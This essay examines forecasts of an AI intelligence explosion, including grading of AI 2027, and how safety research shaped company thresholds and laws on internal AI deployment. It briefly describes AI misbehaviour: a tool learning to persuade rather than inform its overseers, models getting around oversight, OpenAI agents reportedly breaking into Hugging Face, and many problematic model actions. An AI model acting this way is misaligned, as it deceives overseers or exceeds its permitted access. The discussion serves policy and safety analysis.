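Moravec estimated in his book *Mind Children* that the brain does the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second. By 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator was faster than that, but it was used to simulate the climate and was no more intelligent than other computers. Moravec had forecast the hardware correctly, but researchers took many more years to learn how to use such hardware for AI.

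Good's failed forecast is only weak evidence about his judgment. Someone who calls an event "more probable than not" may mean 55%, and should then be wrong 45% of the time. You can only judge such forecasts by looking at many of them together.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess the accuracy of AI forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

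Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about the field. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. This seems unfair, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The data fit the second joke better, which is that AI is always about twenty years away. About a third of the predictions they attributed to experts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that expertise had not improved the predictions.

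People still repeat that conclusion, but it came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

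Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. So the predictions do differ by occupation, though perhaps only because people who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it.

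The clustering around twenty years largely remains after the correction, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. On a graph of years ahead, a prediction of "twenty years" made in 1970, which was wrong, looks identical to one made in 2010, which may turn out to be right. The pattern does suggest that the dates had little to do with the state of the technology, since people kept predicting twenty years while the technology changed.

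Armstrong and Sotala's better argument, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that people become good at forecasting when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait that long for feedback. The obvious remedy is to make many smaller predictions that can be checked sooner.

### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts AI development in unusual detail. It starts in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants that can order a burrito but struggle to find users. A fictional company called OpenBrain then uses its AI to speed up its own research. OpenBrain has superhuman coders by March 2027 and goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within the year. The scenario includes figures for benchmark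 scores, revenue and computing power that readers can check against real events.

*AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion in 2027, but its authors did not think one would probably happen by then. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance, was 2028. A median can fall later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that about four out of five possible futures would be slower.

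In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what happened in its first months. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to its prediction and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By July, with more data, they thought 75% was closer. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on pace.

Some results were far from 65%. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

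The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved their dates for the 65% pace to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

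Forecasters who grade themselves have many chances to be lenient, and their choices can produce a good grade or a bad one. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a harsher method when they averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Taking the mean of the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. The choice of baseline also mattered for one of their measures, the length of coding task that AI can complete reliably. It scored 104% against their model but 66% against the graph they had published, which contained an error.

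The grade also covers the easier part of the scenario. Until early 2027, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends, as many people who don't expect an intelligence explosion would have done. Its distinctive claim is that progress then becomes enormously faster. A good record on revenue and benchmarks in 2025 shows that the forecasters follow the industry closely, but it is only weak evidence for what they expect afterwards.

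### Later, then earlier

The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's own forecasts have changed. It gives the dates by which each saw a 50% chance of AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some of the older figures are reconstructions from statements about slightly different events.

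| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When the forecast dates moved later over 2025, newspapers reported that experts had postponed the end of humanity. Several newspapers compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than the two or three years his median had moved.

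In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They explained that the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had thought, and that coding agents had become much more useful in practice. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) thought that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in their scenario, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

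METR's report on Anthropic then led forecasters to predict much earlier dates. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

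They reached these dates by several routes. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's finding, the median was February 2027. Nearly all the evidence comes from one company, so the agreement between these estimates offers only limited reassurance. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR misjudged it, the estimates will all be wrong. The authors also warned that they had written the post in a hurry.

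The most striking reversal was in AI's effect on AI research. In February this was the scenario's worst result, with a score of 17%. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that it was also the result that mattered most. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that growth had been roughly as expected but from a lower starting point, because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025. That explanation is fair, but it means they had misjudged the present, which should be easier to judge than the future. By November, they calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Part of that change must reflect better measurement as well as better AI. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's contribution would also shrink the five-month lead.

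Kokotajlo's median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 since November 2020, although his forecast then was for a point of no return rather than a particular kind of AI. If he had followed the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala described, in which the predicted date recedes as time passes, his median would have moved six years later over that period. He may still be wrong, and people will soon be able to tell.

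### Grades from other people

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, is the most informative outside judge of *AI 2027* because it disagreed with the scenario's timeline from the start. Its forecasters had contributed to the timeline research but didn't expect superhuman coders until 2032, citing obstacles in research, commercial distractions and government intervention. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, from April 2026, moved that date to 2031. It also found many parallels between the scenario and the news, including Anthropic's model Mythos, which had become very good at hacking as a side effect of getting better at code.

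Some of the parallels FutureSearch draws between the scenario and real events are loose. In the scenario, the company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the US government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the two have little in common beyond involving safety and politics. FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to score. After a year of parallels it called "scarily close", it moved its forecast by only one year, which is probably a better guide to how much weight it gave them.

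*AI 2027 Tracker*, run by an unaffiliated enthusiast in Hamburg, scores the scenario more systematically. It follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, and in April 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as either only beginning to show results or not yet testable. Capabilities tended to arrive later than predicted, and developments in security and government earlier. If this pattern holds, plans to deal with the dangers once the capabilities arrive could start too late.

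Forecasts that many people make in advance under the same rules are a better source than either of these. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the newsletter AI Digest, analyses a set of such forecasts. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted benchmark scores and other results for the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the actual best score was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against an actual 80.9%) and far too low for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion).

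Half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their year-ahead forecasts were about as accurate as those of the forecasters who expected it later. So accuracy a year ahead doesn't show who is right about the decade, even when the questions are about AI and the forecasters care about the answer.

### What AI researchers think

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed people who publish on AI about an argument close to Good's: if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the answers with those from two later surveys. In all three surveys, the median respondent thought the argument was 41% to 60% likely to be broadly correct.

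Respondents were more doubtful about how quickly AI would surpass humans. In all three surveys, the median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching their level was 10%. The median chance that this would happen within thirty years was 50% in the first survey and 60% in the later ones. The typical respondent therefore didn't expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. That opinion hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although AI changed a great deal, which suggests that respondents were judging the argument in the abstract.

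Nobody can check those answers until AI does nearly all research. But the same experts predicted when AI would reach earlier milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions from 2016 and found them remarkably good. By 2023, the only result outside the experts' 90% range was that AI still could not beat people at the video game Angry Birds. The magazine's reviewer was less impressed after looking at a second survey, from 2022. Still, AI researchers seem to have had some idea of where their field was going over six or seven years.

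*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Fifteen thought that having good research ideas, or recognising them, would be harder to automate than carrying them out.

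These numbers don't represent the profession as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through workshops, several of which were on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI alignment. This approach was unlikely to reach people who had never thought about an intelligence explosion, and those who thought the idea was nonsense had little reason to accept an invitation. Field and colleagues did look for contrarians, and they say that they are not measuring a consensus.

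Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher explained that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. A professor said that academics look uninformed if they don't criticise something. Academics also risked being called crackpots if they talked about an intelligence explosion.

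The company researchers and the academics both have reasons to be biased. Companies need investors and attract people who believe in the technology, while universities reward doubt. The company researchers could also use models that outsiders had not seen. Progress in coding since the interviews has been closer to what they expected. On research ideas, METR's finding that AI still needed human help with the most important work is closer to what the academics expected.

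### Did the sceptics do better?

The best test of sceptical forecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters were more sceptical about AI. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level general AI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

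By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the predictions. These are the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU exam | 7.2% | 25% |
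| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results surprised both groups, the sceptics more than the experts. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models produced all four, so it is fairer to treat them as something like one large surprise, which the experts had considered two to four times as likely as the sceptics had.

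Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group, and both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies. Individuals in either group did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule.

The institute then asked whether people with accurate short-term forecasts were more or less worried about human extinction. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, so asking the best forecasters can't settle the argument until at least 2030, when the next questions come due. For now, the tournament gives good reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow AI progress, but it doesn't show that fast progress ends in catastrophe.

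### Acting on a wide forecast

Forecasters who share data, a model and a workplace can still disagree by decades. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
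| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Whether a range from 2027 to 2070 is useful depends on the decision. Suppose that in August 2026 someone was choosing between safety projects that had to finish before the forecast event. All three forecasters would have given a one-year project a better than even chance of finishing in time, and a ten-year project a worse than even chance. They would have disagreed only about projects lasting between about 15 months and three and a half years. The forty years between Kokotajlo's last date and Lifland's hardly matter for this choice.

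Forecasts are most dangerous to people who plan for a single date. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people treat the median as a deadline and assume that work finished after it won't count. By definition, half of the probability lies after the median. The post also suggests that plans that change with every new forecast may depend too much on forecasts. Someone who followed the AI Futures Project's forecasts between April 2025 and November 2026 would have been relieved and then alarmed, although the underlying problem changed much less than the forecasts did.

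In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar lesson from the November update. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback if things take longer. By that standard, a funder might pay for a three-year project that produces something usable every six months, but should be wary of one that produces nothing usable until the end.

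## What has the research changed in companies, laws and research priorities?

In 2012, the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford were the organisations that worked most directly on the danger from superintelligent AI. By late 2026, leading AI companies had included thresholds for self-improving AI in their safety rules, California and New York had laws covering AI used only inside a company, and Britain's prime minister had warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Researchers who studied the singularity contributed to some of this, but it is much harder to find evidence that they made anyone safer.

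### An institute that changed its mind

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because he assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he gave up that assumption after looking into it, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what is now called alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and careful reasoning. It then sold its name and its conference, the Singularity Summit, and took its current name in January 2013.

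People kept asking the charity evaluator GiveWell whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, replied in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. He suspected that the institute's arguments would increase the risk of a catastrophe if people accepted them.

The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness", which would tell the builders of the first superintelligence how to give it goals acceptable to people. Karnofsky put the chance that switching on the machine would lead to disaster above 90%, even if the work had gone as well as possible and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had found no mistake in the argument for its design. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results, and that this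 plan would risk the world on an untested theory.

Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build advanced AI as a tool than as an agent, which carries out its own plans. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it compares routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to you. Nearly all existing programs could run as tools, so he expected that a superintelligent program could too. It might even help people solve the Friendliness problem. The institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, and Karnofsky feared that it was directing people towards the more dangerous design. He also doubted that the institute was competent. He concluded that withholding money was probably better for the institute's own mission than donating, although he thought it should have some funding.

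Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and agreed with the complaints about the institute's past competence. He admitted that it had not clearly answered the others in writing. Yudkowsky defended the research itself, arguing that a tool is safe only if people can check its advice. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody can tell from the sequence whether the protein will work. If its designers reward it for explanations that people accept, it may learn to persuade them instead of informing them. A safe tool would therefore need much of the same research as a safe agent. He added that plenty of software already acted without asking for permission, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mix.

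Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about agents. The first popular chatbots resembled the tools Karnofsky had described, but companies soon let them run programs and carry out long tasks, because people found that more useful. Karnofsky was right to want experiments, though. Companies now train their systems on examples and rewards rather than specifying their goals in a formula, so a theory of the correct formula would have been hard to apply.

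### What persuaded the critic

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he now took the danger from AI seriously. He was then helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. He explained his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which is about the best record of how this research changed a decision.

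In 2012, Karnofsky had assumed that any subject this important must have experts. Because few of them endorsed the institute, he presumed they knew of a strong objection that they had not bothered to publish. He guessed that it was something like his point about tools. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no particular objection.

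Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted praise, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that AI researchers had no hidden objection. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how either kind of system reached its conclusions.

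Most of this evidence was about experts, with very little about AI itself. Karnofsky learned that nobody had refuted the argument, which didn't show that it was correct but was a good enough reason to fund research into whether it was. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he said that Open Philanthropy would place a larger "bet" on the subject in 2016 than on any of its other areas. It later recommended grants to MIRI of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

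The evidence for this effect is strong but imperfect. Karnofsky, who made the decision, had publicly argued for the opposite one and then explained what changed his mind. But he had also grown closer to the effective altruism community, which took these arguments seriously. He says this made him more inclined to trust them, and people can be wrong about which reasons persuaded them.

### Persuasion without a solution

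MIRI's funding did not produce a solution. The institute turned to the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents in 2013 and to a new programme with more engineering in 2017. In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced the $7.7 million grant, Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

MIRI settled on politics because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Most of its researchers had said in an autumn 2023 poll that they expected human-level AI within ten years. An article by Yudkowsky had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer had opened a forum on AI by asking the participants how likely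 they thought doomsday was.

MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not go that far, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later. It thought even this was "very unlikely to save us", but preferred it to every other plan.

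One person at MIRI disagreed with the change, and thought that the institute was better suited to research and that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Another critic, commenting on the announcement, predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical work, an outcome MIRI had no good way to rule out.

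MIRI was much better at convincing people that there was a problem than at solving it. This has value, since someone who hears of the problem may solve it. But people can accept that AI could kill everyone and still disagree about what to do next. Some funded alignment research, some took up forecasting or policy, and some founded AI companies. Donors can also measure persuasion much more easily than safety, because they can count readers or signatures but have no way to observe the probability of a catastrophe. An organisation may therefore be getting further from its goal while all its visible results improve.

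Funders learned from the failure of MIRI's programme that the group's preferred route to alignment was unlikely to be ready soon. The failure is weaker evidence that alignment is out of reach, because MIRI was a small group with unusual methods and most of the relevant AI systems did not exist yet.

### Thresholds in company rules

AI companies began writing formal rules for catastrophic risks in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December.

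Such rules are best suited to dangers that arise from customers' use of a model. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the company can refuse to release it. The danger from self-improvement begins when the company uses the model for its own research. Withholding the model from the public does not prevent that, so a useful threshold has to restrict the company's own use.

| Company and date of rule | Threshold for AI research | What follows |
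|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI progress is twice as fast as its best earlier sustained pace, or Anthropic expects it to be, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic addresses the risk in published reports, which outsiders can review |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security, and no deployment until OpenAI has reduced the risk enough |
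| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development, which halts until OpenAI has defined them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially sped up AI progress, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety review before large-scale use inside the company |

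The same rate of progress can reach one company's threshold and fall well short of another's. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm a fivefold pace, it would make as much progress in that time as it would in 15 months at the 2024 rate.

OpenAI's other test for the Critical level, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the framework has no criterion for recognising one and doesn't define what safeguards would be sufficient. It also points out that in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5, outside organisations had tested for biological and cyber risks, but self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. OpenAI would therefore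 decide for itself whether it had crossed the threshold that requires it to stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, whether or not the company intends to release the model. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. This suggests that the company uses the levels in practice, although cybersecurity is a separate category from self-improvement.

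Anthropic (2026) dropped its unconditional promise to pause when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and relies heavily on risk reports and external reviews. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

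A company under competitive pressure might have broken its promise to pause, so replacing that promise with the new system may have given up less than it seems. The new system has also been valuable because it allowed METR to say publicly that Anthropic's models had plausibly passed an early warning threshold. But readers of METR's review cannot make Anthropic slow down.

### From company rules to law

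GovAI says company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Both state laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, much as several companies were already doing voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a separate category for self-improvement, but the contents of its *Frontier Governance Framework* list no risk tier for it. The tiers listed are for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. The loss-of-control tier may cover some of the same risks, but a company can lose control of a system without an intelligence explosion, and AI progress could become dangerously fast while every system still obeyed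 its developer.

A more serious gap in the laws concerns AI that companies use internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined this gap in detail in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Product laws usually assume that a product endangers people only after its release, but an AI that does research for its developer may never be released. It may also have fewer safeguards than any public version, and permission to change code and start training runs.

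As the laws stood in January 2026, they dealt with this only in part:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Probably, though nobody has tested this |
| What do regulators regularly see? | Confidential summaries every quarter | Confidential summaries every quarter | A general framework; detailed reports only for models on the market |
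| How soon must companies report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reporting applies throughout a model's life |

The state laws are the most explicit, requiring developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the people overseeing it. New York also makes large developers register every two years so that officials know whom to regulate. California has no register but, unlike New York, protects employees who report dangers.

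Europe's AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company using AI to speed up its commercial models could not claim this exemption. The code of practice requires a new assessment when a model changes materially, and the company decides which changes are material.

That discretion matters a lot for a system that improves continuously. Kwon and Casper describe an AI that a company assesses in January and then trains a little every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was big enough to report. The regulator eventually receives a quarterly summary, but it doesn't get the underlying data and can't check the summary independently. Faster progress makes this worse, because at twice the old pace each quarter contains what used to be six months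 of progress, and at five times the pace it contains 15 months.

The regulators also lack the data they would need to tell whether an intelligence explosion had begun. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still found that mandatory reporting either failed to cover AI research inside companies adequately or did not specify what to measure. Public remarks can't replace such reporting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said by January 2026 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code, but Anthropic later reported "over 80%" of approved code for May. The two figures may measure different things, but an official who had only these could conclude that automation had declined. METR got much better data because Anthropic chose to give it access.

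A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further by letting officials demand code, training data and the model itself. However, its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a system leaves its developer's custody. Officials could still ask for a secret internal system, but they would already have to know which developer to ask.

### Three requests to governments

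Research on the subject has spread well beyond the groups that started it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit known for its work on nuclear communications and ransomware, now has a Recursive Self-Improvement Initiative. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the initiative, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary AI development, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

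The most prominent proposals so far are in Chan and colleagues' paper from September 2026. Its 22 authors put their names to the analysis itself rather than to a petition. They include Hinton and two other Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, noted that they also include the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic. These people know what happens inside the companies, and some have a financial interest in the rules that result. Their authorship doesn't commit their employers to anything.

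They want governments to start by learning more about automated AI research. Companies would report standard measures, such as the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress and how the research budget is divided between people, experiments and AI labour. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they oversee their internal systems. Governments could go further and place independent inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power stations.

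Chan and colleagues also ask for ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could set safety conditions for continued development or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and require some AI systems to work on networks with no outside connection. Countries could share information about incidents, work out how to verify an agreement, and run war games. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government might abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

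Finally, they want society to prepare for the results with emergency plans, faster government decisions, better defences against biological attacks, and safeguards against officials who might use AI to escape legal limits. Some of these measures would be worth taking even without an intelligence explosion.

The case for better information is the strongest, because gathering it costs relatively little and could show whether the other measures are necessary. The case would be stronger if governments said in advance how they would act on the information. Chan and colleagues mostly list things that policymakers "should consider". They don't say how fast progress would have to be before a government should pause anything, so two governments could accept everything in the paper and still respond to the same data in opposite ways.

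The clearest government statement came two months later, on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it could be close to improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

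Disclosure and independent checks match much of what Chan and colleagues wanted first. No public evidence shows that their paper prompted the speech, and by November Burnham had many other reasons to worry. The proposal is still a plan for negotiations. Business Quarter (2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could surpass the best human researchers in the same year that diplomats discuss those principles.

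### Would it have happened anyway?

By 2026, companies could see that AI was helping to build AI without having read Good or Bostrom. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic was in the low single digits as recently as January 2025, before it rose. Managers would have wanted to measure that rise for commercial reasons, and security staff would have worried about it. Politicians would probably have asked questions after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even if nobody had ever used the word "singularity".

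The dates suggest that the research still made a difference. OpenAI says it first published its framework well before models came near their present capabilities, including in self-improvement. The company has an interest in appearing far-sighted, but the framework does date from 2023. Customers and insurers were unlikely to be asking for a limit on AI research then, but researchers had been describing the danger for decades.

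| Change | Evidence that the research contributed | Would it have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's funding | Strong, because Karnofsky explained his decision | Probably later, from other donors |
| Company thresholds for AI research | Fairly strong, because companies wrote them before AI did much of the work | Eventually, perhaps in a different form |
| State laws and the EU code | Moderate, because legislators drew on company frameworks that also covered weapons and hacking | Probably, but perhaps without the rules on internal use |
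| The British statement | Weak, because only the subject and the timing fit | Quite possibly |

The laws' provisions on internal use are the part most likely to come from this research. Legislators have little reason to regulate an ordinary product before anyone can buy it, but they have a very good reason to regulate AI that early if the most dangerous system might be one that is designing its successor.

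Even where a rule would have come anyway, the research may have brought it forward. How much that helps depends on when AI takes over AI research. Suppose that without the research, legislators would have written these laws in 2028 instead of 2025. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, some rules will be in place instead of none. If it happens in 2040, legislators would have had twelve years to catch up, and the early start will have gained them little except practice.

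### Has the risk fallen?

A rule can reduce risk only if it changes what people do. Anthropic's threshold led to a risk report, an outside review and a dispute over whether a figure of 1.97 should count as below two. As far as outsiders can tell, it has not changed any decision about which model to build.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had acted in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without known real-world harm. If that number rises next year, the models may be behaving worse, or the companies may be looking harder. New reporting rules would encourage companies to look harder, so a successful law could increase the count.

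Better evidence would be a company refusing to use an AI system for research in its own laboratory because the system had failed a safety test, or a regulator getting a dangerous problem fixed after reading a quarterly summary. Those summaries are confidential, so a regulator may already have done this without the public knowing.

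## Does attention to a singularity distract from the harms AI does now?

AI already hurts people without being superintelligent. Criminals use it for fraud, and employers use it to monitor workers and dismiss those who fall behind. Many critics argue that talk of a singularity diverts attention, money or regulation from such harms. Whether they are right depends on whether people would do more about fraud or surveillance at work if they talked less about a singularity.

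### The dispute of September 2026

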